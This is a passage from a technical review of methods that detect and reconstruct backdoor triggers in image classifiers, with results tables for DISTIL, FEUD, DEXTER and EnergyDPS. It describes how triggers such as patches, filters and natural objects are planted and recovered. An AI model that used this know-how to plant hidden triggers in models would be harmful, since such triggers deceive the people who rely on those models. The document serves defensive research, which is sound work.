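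| 3 | As round 2, with adversarial training | 82.0 | 65.8 | 78.4 |
| 4 | One source class per trigger; conditions on place or colour | 79.3 | 62.1 | 84.6 |
| 11 | Up to about 130 classes and four triggers; decoy triggers | 61.7 | 59.3 | 80.4 |

In rounds 0 and 1, K-Arm beat DISTIL by 7 to 8 points, which is unsurprising because the triggers were single-colour polygons, much like the small patches K-Arm looks for. K-Arm's lead in round 3 is harder to explain, because that round included colour filters, which K-Arm can't represent, and adversarially trained models, for which Mirzaei and colleagues expect pixel searches to be misleading. In round 11, K-Arm did only a little better than guessing, while DISTIL reached 80.4%.

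It is unclear whether these figures are accuracies or AUCs. The main text of *DISTIL* reports them as accuracies, but the appendix lists the same six averages for DISTIL as AUCs, with standard deviations of 0.2 to 1.3 over ten runs. The difference matters when comparing them with the programme's own results. Reese and colleagues list an AUC of 0.86 for one team's inversion method in the image-classification round of September 2022, which appears to be round 11. DISTIL's 80.4 is lower if it is an AUC, but the two numbers aren't directly comparable if it is an accuracy.

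Mirzaei and colleagues also adapted DISTIL to object detectors, which draw a box around each object. They added a gradient that drags the boxes towards a corner of the image, and included how far the boxes moved in the score. The method classified 63.7% of the models correctly, 9.4 points above the best competitor in their comparison, but this is still weak if about half the models are backdoored, as is usual in TrojAI. Reese and colleagues report AUCs of 0.96 and 0.93 for another inversion method in the programme's two object-detection rounds. Teams in the programme could tailor their methods to each round, so their results are not a fair baseline, but they show that the problem is more tractable than 63.7% suggests.

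### How much the diffusion model contributes

Mirzaei and colleagues then removed or replaced parts of DISTIL. The default version uses GLIDE, a diffusion model trained on about 64 million images, and generates triggers without using clean images.

| Version | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 83.1 | 82.9 | 79.5 | 78.4 | 84.6 | 80.4 |
| Default plus clean images | 84.5 | 83.6 | 82.4 | 81.8 | 86.0 | 83.9 |
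| Pixel search with clean images | 74.5 | 73.0 | 65.2 | 64.9 | 60.5 | 57.4 |
| No injected noise | 81.9 | 80.5 | 76.3 | 74.4 | 81.6 | 76.9 |
| Fixed settings | 80.6 | 76.4 | 72.8 | 74.1 | 78.0 | 73.3 |
| One source class per target | 78.0 | 79.1 | 73.9 | 75.9 | 82.3 | 75.6 |
| ImageNet diffusion model | 81.9 | 80.3 | 78.4 | 78.2 | 81.0 | 78.4 |
| LSUN diffusion model | 78.6 | 74.2 | 73.8 | 75.1 | 80.3 | 77.0 |

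Replacing the diffusion model with a pixel search lowered the score the most. In round 4, when both methods had clean images, diffusion scored 86.0% and the pixel search scored 60.5%, a gap of 25.5 points. The same gap was 10 points in round 0 and 26.5 in round 11. The default version, which uses diffusion without clean images, scored 84.6% in round 4, so comparing the pixel search with it gives a gap of 24.1 points and slightly understates the benefit of diffusion.

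These gaps measure the effect of removing DISTIL's only image prior. They don't show that pixel searches fail in general, since K-Arm scored 79.3% in round 4 with only a hand-written penalty on mask size.

Injecting noise helped much less. Without it, the scores fell by 1.2 to 4.0 points, and the drop in round 0 was no bigger than the standard deviation between runs. Mirzaei and colleagues normally chose the noise strength and acceptance threshold using TrojAI's labelled training models. Fixing these settings at 0.3 and 0.95 instead had a larger effect, lowering the scores by 2.5 to 7.1 points. A defender with a single suspect model and no labelled collection would probably get results closer to these lower scores.

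Swapping the diffusion model gives a rough idea of how much the prior's training data matters. A model trained on about a million ImageNet pictures lost at most 3.6 points. One trained on LSUN, a collection of photographs of scenes such as bedrooms and churches and of some common objects, lost 3.3 to 8.7 points, more than the "modest" change the paper describes. Even so, it beat the pixel search in every round, and by nearly 20 points in rounds 4 and 11. The planted triggers were coloured polygons and photo filters, so learning what bedrooms look like can't have helped much. The diffusion model probably helped mainly by excluding noise, and the particular objects it had learned to generate seem to have mattered less.

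### What a full-frame picture can show

All of these scores measure detection. To show how closely the recovered triggers resemble the real ones, Mirzaei and colleagues provide only pictures, with no numerical measure and no test in which people try to identify the triggers. One figure places triggers recovered by several methods next to poisoned images from five TrojAI rounds. They say DISTIL's triggers closely match the real ones, while the others often look like noise. Another figure shows patterns recovered from a CIFAR-10 model with a small patch trigger, which they say capture the trigger's characteristic features.

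The most useful pictures come from clean models, for which DISTIL produced noisy patterns with no coherent structure. This is some evidence that the shapes seen with backdoored models come from the classifier, because if the diffusion model were generating them on its own, similar shapes should have appeared with clean models too. The noisy patterns are also a little surprising, since one might have expected a clean classifier to steer the diffusion model towards a recognisable traffic sign. The classifier's gradients and the injected noise seem able to pull the run well away from natural images, so the prior seems weaker in practice than one might expect from its 64 million training images. Both points remain uncertain because they rest on a handful of selected pictures.

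An experiment on traffic-sign classifiers with 43 classes gives indirect evidence of how closely the recovered triggers resemble the real ones. DISTIL identified the correct target class about 72% of the time, compared with 65% for BTI-DBF and 42% for Neural Cleanse. In the models where DISTIL was wrong, an inspector who looked only at the strongest trigger would have seen one for the wrong class.

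Mirzaei and colleagues also used the recovered triggers to remove backdoors from CIFAR-10 models. They added each trigger to clean images, kept the correct labels, and fine-tuned the classifier on these images together with 1% of the clean training data. The planted triggers' attack success rate (ASR) fell to an average of 8.6% over ten attacks, compared with about 10.5% with triggers from BTI-DBF. They take this as evidence that the recovered triggers closely resemble the planted ones.

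The warping attack is a good reason not to infer from a drop in attack success rate (ASR) that the recovered trigger looks like the real one. DISTIL adds the same picture to every image, and no fixed picture can reproduce a warp. Yet fine-tuning with DISTIL's triggers reduced the warp's ASR from 85.7% to 10.5%, so the drop must have some other cause. The recovered trigger may have activated some of the same internal features as the warp, or the fine-tuning may have weakened the backdoor by itself. Testing a classifier fine-tuned on the 1% of clean data alone would help separate these explanations, but the comparison doesn't include one.

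Small patches raise other problems. A planted polygon covers part of a sign and hides what is underneath, but DISTIL has no mask and adds its picture to the whole frame. Adding the same amount of red to a white sign and a blue sign gives two different colours, so even a perfectly drawn polygon would not have quite the same effect as a sticker. The strength score also measures the effect of the whole picture. If the picture contains a green shape on a mottled background, the inspector can't tell from the score which of the two changed the classifier's answer. The method doesn't include testing the shape by itself, which would be an obvious next step. This kind of picture is best suited to a faint pattern blended over the whole image, although DISTIL's highest detection rates, 91.5% to 94.9%, were for small patches.

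It is also unclear whether a diffusion model will draw such a patch. The denoiser in SmoothInv erased a patch of noise, and *ODPure* (2026), a defence for object detectors, relies on a diffusion model to restore real objects and remove triggers, which the paper describes as high-frequency artefacts outside the model's training distribution. DISTIL has an advantage because it steers towards the trigger at every step, but that may not be enough to produce a small, sharp or noise-like patch.

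### Optimising the whole run

DISTIL consults the classifier about half-finished images and makes one pass through the steps. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, in *DiG-IN* (2024), instead judge only the finished picture, and then go back and change the inputs that produced it. They use Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model that denoises a compressed version of the image, called a latent, and turns it into pixels with a decoder $D$ at the end. With a sampler that adds no randomness along the way, the picture depends entirely on the starting latent $z_T$, the encoded text $C_k$ at each step, and an encoded blank text $\varnothing_k$ that the model uses for contrast. DiG-IN optimises all of these together:

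$$\min_{z_T,\,(C_k),\,(\varnothing_k)} L\Big(D\big(z_0(z_T,(C_k),(\varnothing_k))\big)\Big),$$

where $z_0$ is the finished latent and $L$ is any loss calculated from the classifier. The gradient passes from the classifier through the decoder and back through every denoising step. Storing all the intermediate results would take too much memory, so the method recalculates them as needed.

This solves one problem with DISTIL, because the classifier never receives a noisy image. But each update requires a complete run of the diffusion model and a backward pass through it. The search also usually starts from a text prompt such as "a photograph of" the class. That would be a poor start for finding a trigger, since the classifier may already assign an ordinary picture to that class.

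One of the losses in *DiG-IN* could get around this. It compares two classifiers, $f$ and $g$, and looks for an image that maximises

$$p_f(y\mid x) - p_g(y\mid x),$$

so that $f$ assigns it to class $y$ with confidence and $g$ does not. An ordinary member of the class scores badly, because both classifiers recognise it. Augustin and colleagues compared an ImageNet classifier with one based on CLIP. The search turned up waffles that the CLIP classifier labelled "waffle iron" and spoons on wooden tables that it labelled "wooden spoon". They then found real photographs of the same things, and the CLIP classifier made the same mistakes. For two photographs of waffles, it gave "waffle iron" a probability of 1.00, while the other classifier gave it 0.18 and 0.02.

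If $f$ is the suspect classifier and $g$ is a clean one trained for the same task, this would be a direct search for a natural-object trigger. An image of a fork that only the suspect classifier labels "cicada" would score almost perfectly. Augustin and colleagues did not test any backdoored models, so it is unknown how often the search would find the trigger before some harmless difference between the two networks. A defender would also need the clean classifier.

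Their experiment closest to finding a backdoor concerned accidental shortcuts. An earlier study had identified a neuron in a ResNet-50 as a misleading cue for the class "fiddler crab". Augustin and colleagues used DiG-IN to change the background of a real photograph so that the neuron became more or less active, with a penalty for changing the animal. Raising the activation added sand, and removing the sand cut the classifier's confidence in "fiddler crab" from 0.93 to 0.04 in one example. An older attack raised the same neuron's activation to 9.76, compared with 5.74 for DiG-IN, but its picture consisted mostly of artificial patterns, and the classifier's confidence in the class fell to 0.00. With DiG-IN's picture, the confidence was 0.99. In this case, the more natural picture also showed more clearly what drives the class prediction.

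An edited photograph also avoids some of the problems with DISTIL's full-frame additions, because the cue appears where it belongs in the scene and the inspector can compare the image before and after the edit. Augustin and colleagues note that the search can find any problem case as long as the diffusion model can generate it. The model should be able to generate sand and forks, but a nine-pixel pattern may be lost when the image is compressed into the latent.

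Researchers don't seem to have widely adopted diffusion-guided inversion of classifiers in 2026. Jindal and colleagues still search pixels in their method for CLIP. *TEMPO-Diffusion* (2026) combines trigger inversion with diffusion, but the model suspected of having a backdoor is the diffusion model itself. The paper tests ELIJAH, a defence that recovers triggers from backdoored diffusion models, and finds that recovery often succeeds but is hard to use. The defender must repeat the search for each candidate class, often from several starting points, then generate 512 images per trigger and look through many weak or ambiguous ones. DISTIL avoids much of this work by using its strength score to choose one picture, but on the traffic-sign models that picture was for the wrong class more than a quarter of the time.

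## Redrawing or naming an estimated trigger with diffusion and language models

In DISTIL, the suspect classifier's gradient alters the picture at every denoising step. Other methods involve the classifier less directly in generating the picture. FEUD estimates the trigger with a pixel search and then uses a diffusion model to redraw the estimate. DiffExplainer and DEXTER use the classifier only to choose a text prompt, and TextCAVs produces a list of words and no picture. The results are often clearer, and a word such as "fork" is easier to check than a picture. But if the words leave out something the classifier responds to, the inspector may never learn of it.

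### FEUD

Hayden Moore, David Shriver and two colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University entered FEUD (Feature Embeddings Using Diffusion) in the 2024 competition to find planted trojans. As Casper and colleagues describe it, the first stage is a search for an adversarial patch with three extra terms in the loss. In outline, it looks for a patch $P$ that minimises

$$L\big(f(A(x,P)),t\big) + \lambda_1\,\mathrm{sim}(P,R_t) + \lambda_2\,\mathrm{TV}(P) - \lambda_3\,C(P),$$

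where $A$ pastes the patch onto a photograph $x$, $\mathrm{sim}$ is the patch's similarity to reference pictures $R_t$ of the target class, $\mathrm{TV}$ is the same smoothness penalty as in the BigGAN search, and $C$ is the contrast. Like a similar penalty in that search, the $\mathrm{sim}$ term discourages pictures of the target class itself. In their public code, Moore and Shriver ask the user to supply five pictures that show the target class's typical features. The patch is 64 × 64 pixels by default, the same size as the patches planted in the benchmark.

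The second stage passes the patch to CLIP Interrogator, a program that writes a description of an image. In the third, a diffusion model called OpenJourney v4 redraws the patch, using the patch and the description as inputs. FEUD reports that the description is optional, but that it focused the redrawing and helped put some abstract features into words.

The method works well on the green star trigger, which makes the classifier label wallets as orangutans. The pixel search, aimed at "orangutan", produced a patch that the interrogator described as a green star-shaped object in the middle of a picture. Nothing about orangutans suggests a green star, so this detail almost certainly came from the classifier. The diffusion model then started from an accurate description and a roughly correct image.

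The next table paraphrases the descriptions of nine of the twelve triggers. The descriptions of the other three (a clownfish, a sandwich and a doughnut) were also essentially right.

| Planted trigger | Target class | Description of the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Smiley | Bullfrog | A yellow object with a face |
| Green star | Orangutan | A green star-shaped object |
| Strawberry | Goose | A piece of fruit with a bite taken out |
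| Fork | Cicada | A fork on a plate |
| Apple | Bucket | Someone holding a blue and green object |
| Jaguar fur (style) | Vizsla | A dog standing in grass with a toy |
| Elephant skin (style) | Ice cream | A plate of food with bananas |
| Jellybeans (style) | Ruler | A dog in a basket with a cake |
| Wood grain (style) | Capuchin | Many birds on a tree branch |

All four style triggers got wrong descriptions. A vizsla is a breed of dog, so for the jaguar trigger the patch seems to have shown the target class despite the penalty. Given a vaguely dog-like patch and a prompt about a dog, the diffusion model would tend to draw a more convincing dog. The apple is worse for an inspector, because a blue and green object in someone's hands sounds like a plausible trigger for "bucket". Even a correct description can add details that weren't in the patch. The plate under the fork may have been there,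 or the interrogator may have added it because forks often lie on plates.

Neither the competition report nor the repository's instructions describe testing the redrawn picture on the classifier. The pixel search optimises the patch's effect on the classifier, but nothing in the later stages preserves that effect, so a redrawn fork could look perfect and have an ASR of zero. A defender could easily test this, because the program can save the patch from before the diffusion stage, and both versions could be pasted onto the same photographs. Casper and colleagues judged FEUD's pictures the most realistic in the competition, but the realism comes from the diffusion model and is not evidence about the backdoor. In a June 2024 interview published by Carnegie Mellon University, *Meet the Trojan-Hunting SEI Researchers Improving Computer Vision*, Shriver called the work "very experimental" and the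 results early.

### TextCAVs

*TextCAVs* (Nicolson, Gal and Noble, 2024) measures how sensitive a classifier's prediction of a class is to a concept named in text, without generating an image. A concept activation vector (CAV) is a direction in a network's internal features that corresponds to a concept such as "striped". Finding one normally requires a set of example images for each concept, but TextCAVs uses CLIP's matched text and image representations instead.

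CLIP's representations and the suspect classifier's features are different lists of numbers, so Nicolson and colleagues train a linear map $h$ from the former to the latter, and a second map $g$ in the other direction. Let $u$ be CLIP's representation of an image or text, and $a$ the classifier's features in the layer just before its output. For ordinary images, training minimises

$$\lVert h(u(x)) - a(x)\rVert^2 + \lVert g(a(x)) - u(x)\rVert^2 .$$

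The classifier can't process text, so a word $w$ has no classifier features to match. Training instead passes the word's representation $u(w)$ through both maps and penalises any difference between the result, $g(h(u(w)))$, and $u(w)$. It does the same for images. For an ImageNet classifier, training the two maps used a fifth of the training images, but after that each new concept requires only its name.

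The word's vector in the classifier's feature space is $h(u(w))$. The directional derivative measures how fast the score for class $t$ rises as the features move in that direction. From this layer the class scores are a linear function of the features, so the gradient is just the row of weights $W_t$ for the class, and

$$S(w,t) = W_t \cdot h(u(w)).$$

This calculation doesn't need an image. Suppose there are only three features, the weights for "cicada" are (2, −1, 1), and the vector for "fork" is (0.5, 0.2, 0.1). The sensitivity is 1.0 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.9.

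Ranking words by this number alone would mostly return the class's natural features. For "bucket" in a clean ImageNet classifier, the top words include "watering can", "flower pot" and "laundry basket", and a planted "apple" would have to compete with them. For the competition, Nicolson therefore ranked words by

$$S_{\text{suspect}}(w,t) - S_{\text{clean}}(w,t)$$

and showed the top five for each class. If "insect" scores 3.0 in both classifiers, it drops out, while a fork that scores 0.9 in one and 0.1 in the other moves up. The candidate words came from a language model that listed words similar to each ImageNet class. Nicolson also named all four secret triggers, but contestants could use any means they liked, including testing their own guesses interactively.

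A medical experiment shows why the clean model matters. Nicolson and colleagues trained a chest X-ray classifier on data from which they had removed every patient with a collapsed lung but no support device, such as a tube or pacemaker. They scored 5,000 sentences from radiology reports. Of the 50 sentences with the highest scores for collapsed lung, 44 mentioned support devices and only 2 related to the condition itself. With the unaltered data, 28 of the top 50 related to the condition, but 13 still mentioned devices, so an inspector who saw only that list might well have suspected tampering.

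Nicolson and colleagues suggest three sources of stray words: the classifier may really use unexpected features, the linear map may be inaccurate, or the gradients may be noisy. Noise should matter less here, because the gradient is a row of weights. An inaccurate map is a more serious concern for backdoors, because the map learns from ordinary photographs, which include forks but few or no examples of an artificial trigger. It may therefore not connect the words "white square" with the features that a planted white square activates. TextCAVs also can't return a word that isn't on the list.

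### DiffExplainer and DEXTER

Two related methods search for a prompt. Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues (2024), in *Diffexplainer*, optimise the numerical representation $e$ of one or more words in a prompt to a diffusion model $G$:

$$e^* = \arg\min_e\, \mathbb{E}_z\big[L\big(f(G(z,e)),t\big)\big].$$

The gradient runs back from the classifier through the finished image and the diffusion model to $e$. Each optimisation step uses new starting noise $z$, because a prompt optimised for one noise sample may fail with others. Using a fast diffusion model that generates an image in fewer than ten denoising steps keeps the computation manageable. DiG-IN controls the image's details more closely because it also adjusts the starting noise.

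Pennisi and colleagues used the method to look for misleading cues in ordinary classifiers. For an older ImageNet network, the prompt for "bee" produced flowers, the one for "flagpole" produced the US flag, and the one for "dog sled" produced dogs, snow and trees but no sled. An earlier GAN-based method generated bees for "bee". Pennisi and colleagues argue that the GAN hid the bias because it could only reproduce the kinds of image in its training data. They also trained an age classifier on faces in which each age group came from a single ethnic group, and the generated faces showed this link between age and ethnicity. Depending on its random start, the search sometimes gets stuck and produces unclear pictures.

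The optimised numbers needn't correspond to any real word. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) requires actual words. The language model BERT fills in the blanks in a template such as "a picture of a … with … and …", and a learnable vector placed before the template influences which words it chooses. DEXTER picks one word for each blank while still letting gradients through, translates the words into the vocabulary of the diffusion model's text encoder, and generates an image. It then uses the classifier's loss to update the vector. This gradient was too weak alone, so DEXTER also stores the word with the best average loss for each blank and trains BERT to predict it.

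Carnemolla and colleagues tried the prompts on 30 ImageNet classes, with 100 images per class. On average, the classifier assigned about 75 of the 100 images to the intended class, compared with 65 when the prompt contained only the class name. Most of the gain came from the 15 classes whose most important features are misleading cues, where the average rose from 43 to 63. For the other 15, it rose from 86 to 88. The results varied widely between classes, but the pattern makes sense because a class name poorly describes a cue that isn't part of the object.

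The words alone can suggest which cues a classifier relies on. For Waterbirds, a dataset that mostly shows water birds on water and land birds on land, DEXTER's words for the two classes were "seas, sea, lake, harbor" and "fence, woods, jungle, backyard", none of which names a bird. For a blond-hair classifier trained on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces with few blond men, the words included "woman" and "girl".

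DEXTER can also write a report on a class. It generates 50 images that the classifier assigns to the class, a vision-language model captions each one, and another copy of the model summarises the captions. This last step can distort the findings. One age classifier learnt from data in which men were overrepresented among people in their twenties. The report on that age group lists skin tone and idealised facial features as possible biases before it mentions a "slight focus" on men. This emphasis may be partly because the captioning instructions specify ethnicity and age but not gender. People rated the report 4.2 out of 5 on average, but they knew about the gender bias when they read it.

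Both groups studied biases that classifiers learn from skewed data, and neither describes a test on a planted backdoor. A natural-object trigger is similar to such a bias, so the methods might transfer. One obvious problem is that neither search penalises the class name, and "cicada" is a good prompt for the class "cicada". To collect several words for a class with DEXTER, Carnemolla and colleagues run the search repeatedly and exclude the words from earlier runs. A defender could partly solve the problem by excluding the class name and its synonyms from the start.

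### The text bottleneck

A text prompt can't specify a trigger that has no short description. A nine-pixel colour pattern contains 27 numbers with 256 possible values each, or 216 bits. DEXTER's longest template has six blanks, each filled from BERT's vocabulary of 30,522 entries, so a completed prompt carries at most about 89 bits. "A small square of random colours" accurately describes many patterns, and a diffusion model would draw a different one each time. A slight warp is no easier to describe. DiffExplainer's prompts aren't limited to a vocabulary, but its pictures are still limited to what the diffusion model can draw from a prompt.

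Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, make a more general argument, as part of the case for EnergyDPS, their method of steering diffusion without text. Let $p$ be the distribution of images that the diffusion model produces without a prompt, and $s(x)$ the activation under study. The divergence $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)$ measures how far another distribution $q$ departs from $p$, and is zero when they are the same. Among all distributions with an average activation of at least $m$, the closest to $p$ has the form

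$$q^*(x) \propto p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)},$$

where $\beta \ge 0$ sets the average to $m$. Substituting this into the definition of the divergence shows that any other distribution $q$ satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\|p) - \mathrm{KL}(q^*\|p) = \mathrm{KL}(q\|q^*) + \beta\big(\mathbb{E}_q[s]-m\big).$$

If $q$ also reaches the required activation, the last term can't be negative, so $q$ departs from natural images by at least $\mathrm{KL}(q\|q^*)$ more than necessary. A prompt search can find only distributions that some prompt produces. If none of them is close to $q^*$, the search produces less natural images or a weaker activation. Zhou and colleagues call this the prompt information bottleneck.

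They expect the loss to be mild for class outputs, since a prompt can usually match the label, and severe for features inside the network. A backdoor falls between these cases. The target class has a name, but the defender is looking for a different trigger for the same output, which may be a fork or a pattern with no name. The bound doesn't give the size of the loss for a particular trigger. It also takes the diffusion model's images as the ideal starting point, so a pattern that the model never generates is missing from $q^*$ as well.

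Zhou and colleagues steered a diffusion model towards an internal feature of a vision network. As they increased the picture's agreement with a fixed text prompt, the feature's activation stayed between about 16 and 18, but the picture's content changed substantially. So even if a trigger redrawn by FEUD still worked on the classifier, the description used to redraw it could have changed what it showed.

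### From a word to a photograph

In return for these losses, the defender gets a named hypothesis that can be tested on real photographs without the generator. Carnemolla and colleagues tested their bias words this way, using CLIP to compare them with the photographs in CelebA and Waterbirds. They then sorted the photographs into groups and retrained the classifiers to do well on the worst group. Accuracy on that group rose from 47.7% with ordinary training to 91.3% on CelebA, and from 62.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds. The same retraining with the true group labels reached 90.0% and 89.9%, so the words were about as useful as the labels for this purpose.

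*Explaining in Diffusion* (Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag, 2024) tests named attributes by editing photographs. A vision-language model lists attributes that might matter, such as "beard" and particular types of beard. A diffusion-based editor adds each one to a set of photographs, and the method ranks the attributes by the classifier's average score on the edited images. A defender could compare "fork" with "spoon" this way. The editor may change more than the named attribute, though, so photographs of real forks would give stronger evidence. The planted fork in the benchmark fails on most images, so before rejecting "fork", a defender should compare the photographs' success rate with their rate on a clean classifier.

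## How the strength of the prior trades readability against faithfulness

Every method so far relies on some prior, and a stronger prior tends to make the pictures more readable but less faithful. Researchers debated this trade-off for ordinary networks before it came up in backdoor research, and a May 2026 paper formalizes it.

### The 2017 debate about feature visualisation

*Feature Visualization* (2017), by Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert, arranges methods for visualising ordinary networks by how strongly they constrain the image. At the weak end, the search has no constraints and returns noise. Next come penalties on fine detail, then a requirement that the image still activate the neuron after random shifts and rotations, then learned priors such as GANs. At the strong end, researchers search a dataset for the images that most activate a neuron, rather than synthesising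 new ones.

Weak and strong priors typically lead to different mistakes. A neuron that is active on photographs of birds might respond to the beak or to the sky behind it, and the photographs alone may not show which. A search that builds a picture from scratch has no reason to add sky unless the neuron responds to it, which was a main reason Olah and colleagues synthesised images. But an unconstrained search activates neurons with patterns that don't occur in real life. Learned priors gave the most photorealistic pictures, though they warn that it may be unclear what came from the network and what came from the prior. With a strong enough prior, the search becomes much like looking through the dataset, so the picture can include sky even if the neuron responds only to the beak.

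Hand-written penalties also have drawbacks. A penalty on fine detail discourages real edges along with noise, which is a problem for a trigger like a nine-pixel checkerboard. A clear picture can mislead even without a generator. One neuron's visualisation looked like the top of a dog's head. When Olah and colleagues generated several pictures for that neuron and rewarded differences between them, some had no eyes, and the researchers concluded that the neuron mostly responded to the texture of fur. One of the photographs that activated it showed a spoon of similar colour and texture.

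### The most natural way to reach a given activation

Zhou and colleagues replace the spectrum with an optimisation problem, the same one that lies behind their argument about prompts. As before, $p(x)$ is the probability of image $x$ among natural images, $s(x)$ is the activation under study, and $q(x)$ is the distribution of the images that a visualisation method produces. They measure faithfulness by the average activation of those images, $\mathbb{E}_q[s]$, and readability by how close $q$ is to $p$, using the KL divergence,

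$$\mathrm{KL}(q\|p) = \sum_x q(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}.$$

It grows as $q$ concentrates on images that are rare under $p$, and is infinite if $q$ ever produces an image with $p(x)=0$. The goal is to minimize it while keeping the average activation at least $m$.

The exponential form of the solution takes only a few lines to derive. Give the activation requirement a multiplier $\beta$, and give a second multiplier $\nu$ to the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to each $q(x)$ to zero gives

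$$\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} + 1 - \beta s(x) + \nu = 0,$$

and therefore

$$q(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}}{Z(\beta)}, \qquad Z(\beta)=\sum_x p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}.$$

$Z(\beta)$ only scales the probabilities to add up to 1. Each extra unit of activation multiplies an image's probability, relative to other images, by $e^\beta$, where $\beta$ is the guidance strength. With $\beta=0$, the method ignores the network and draws ordinary natural images. The average activation rises with $\beta$ at a rate equal to the variance of $s$ under $q$, so each achievable $m$ above the natural average corresponds to exactly one $\beta$.

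The same algebra shows how much naturalness must be given up to increase activation. For the best $q$, the divergence is $\beta m - \log Z(\beta)$, and its derivative with respect to $m$ is $\beta$. The first units of activation therefore require little loss of naturalness, and later ones require more and more. A method can lose more naturalness than this for the same activation, but it can't lose less.

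Zhou and colleagues study features inside DINOv3, a general-purpose image network, rather than backdoors, so applying the formula to triggers is an inference. It is a fairly direct one, because the suspect classifier's score for the target class replaces $s$. DISTIL's guidance already has roughly this form, with $s$ as the difference between the raw scores for the target and source classes and $\beta = 1$.

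### A toy example

Suppose the planted trigger is a green star, and some natural object, perhaps a leaf of about the right shape, activates the target class more weakly. The following numbers are invented. The look-alike has $p=10^{-4}$ and $s=5$, the exact trigger has $p=10^{-12}$ and $s=12$, and every other image has $s=0$. Then

$$\frac{q(\text{trigger})}{q(\text{look-alike})} = 10^{-8}\,e^{7\beta},$$

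which exceeds 1 only when $\beta > \ln(10^8)/7 \approx 2.6$.

| $\beta$ | Other images | Look-alike | Exact trigger | Average activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.5% | 1.5% | under 0.01% | 0.07 |
| 2 | 31.0% | 68.2% | 0.8% | 3.5 |
| 2.5 | 2.6% | 69.7% | 27.7% | 6.8 |
| 3 | 0.02% | 7.0% | 92.9% | 11.5 |

At $\beta=2$, a defender would mostly see leaves. The leaf is easy to recognise and activates the target class, so the defender couldn't tell from the picture that the attacker planted something else. Even if the defender required an average activation of 5, the star would appear in only about 7% of the pictures. Stronger guidance solves the problem here, but it can't if the generator gives the star a probability of exactly zero, because $0 \times e^{12\beta}$ is zero for every $\beta$.

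Zhou and colleagues object to keeping only images whose activation exceeds a threshold, because a small change in the threshold can replace one explanation with another. With a threshold of 4, the star would make up one image in 100 million, and with a threshold of 6 it would make up all of them. They also compared thresholding with the exponential approach on points in a plane, where they could calculate everything. At an average score of 7, the thresholded distribution was 0.62 away from the original and the exponential one 0.51, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap.

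The example leaves out adversarial noise. Suppose noise patterns have a total probability of $10^{-30}$ and an activation of 20. The star is then the most common picture for $\beta$ between about 2.6 and 5.2, and noise is the most common above that. If the noise has a probability of $10^{-20}$ instead, it overtakes the leaf at about 2.5, before the star can. Increasing the guidance would then change the output from a readable but wrong picture to noise, and no setting would mostly show the trigger. A range of $\beta$ that mostly shows the trigger exists only if the prior makes noise much rarer than the trigger, relative to how strongly each activates the class.

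### EnergyDPS and its experiments

A diffusion model can't list every image and its probability, so Zhou and colleagues need a way to draw samples from $q$. Their method, EnergyDPS, adapts an earlier technique called diffusion posterior sampling. With $i$ denoising steps left, the diffusion model looks at the noisy image $x_i$ and estimates the finished picture, $\hat x_0(x_i)$. EnergyDPS calculates the activation of that estimate, follows the gradient back through the diffusion model to $x_i$, and shifts the next image accordingly:

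$$x_{i-1} = x'_{i-1} + \zeta_i\,\beta\,\nabla_{x_i}\, s\big(\hat x_0(x_i)\big).$$

Here $x'_{i-1}$ is the image that the diffusion model would have produced by itself, and $\zeta_i$ is a step size. DISTIL gives the classifier the noisy image, while DiG-IN gives it only the finished image and then repeats the whole run. EnergyDPS is a compromise that gives the network under study a denoised image at every step of a single run. The early denoised images are blurry because many pictures are still possible.

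The samples follow $q$ only approximately. An exact correction would depend on how the guidance changes the distribution of half-denoised images, which is unknown. Another network could learn to predict the correction, but it would need retraining for each feature and each $\beta$.

In the main experiment, Zhou and colleagues visualised 100 randomly chosen features of DINOv3 and tuned each method to reach a similar activation. They compared EnergyDPS with MACO, which searches image phases without a generator, and DiffExplainer, which searches for a prompt. They measured image quality with two automatic scores, QualiCLIP and NRQM. Four people who didn't know which method had made the pictures also rated, from 1 to 4, how clearly four pictures per feature shared a concept.

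| Method | Activation | QualiCLIP | NRQM | Human rating | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 16.5 | 0.42 | 4.5 | 2.0 | 48 |
| DiffExplainer | 15.3 | 0.33 | 6.7 | 1.8 | 217 |
| EnergyDPS | 16.2 | 0.58 | 6.8 | 2.9 | 96 |

The human ratings here are averages of the four raters' scores in the appendix, and they differ slightly from the averages in the main text. The raters disagreed a good deal. One gave MACO 2.77 and EnergyDPS 2.90, while another gave them 1.02 and 3.57. Still, all four preferred EnergyDPS, as did two AI raters.

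The stronger image prior gave more readable pictures than MACO's at about the same activation. But activation is a weak measure of faithfulness, because two pictures can activate a feature equally and show different things. Zhou and colleagues showed this with a text prompt, and again when they pulled the picture towards a chosen photograph.

The choice of what to visualise also mattered. With the same sampler, an AI rater gave DINOv3's single neurons an average score of 2.24 and its features 2.90. One neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so a second network had learnt to separate the activity into features, each a combination of activity across neurons. The target class of a backdoored classifier also mixes unrelated things ("cicada" covers both insects and forks), so its pictures may be harder to read than the results for features suggest.

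To test how guidance affects naturalness, Zhou and colleagues took a feature that seems to respond to heart shapes and generated 2,000 images at each of several guidance strengths. They compared each set with unguided images using the kernel inception distance (KID), which is larger when two sets of images differ more. The KID between two unguided sets was 0.32. As the average activation rose to 6.2, 10.3 and 16.2, the KID rose to 29.7, 49.5 and 64.7. This increase agrees with the theory, but it slowed at the end, whereas the KL divergence should rise at an increasing rate. The comparison is a weak test of the theory because KID and KL divergence measure different things and the samples are approximate.

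Stronger guidance can also change the subject of the image. For one feature, weakly guided images showed green surfaces and lines like those of a tennis court, often with no ball, while strongly guided ones consistently showed a tennis ball in more varied surroundings. An inspector who saw images at only one strength could miss the court or the ball, so for a suspect classifier it seems sensible to generate images at several strengths and note what appears or disappears.

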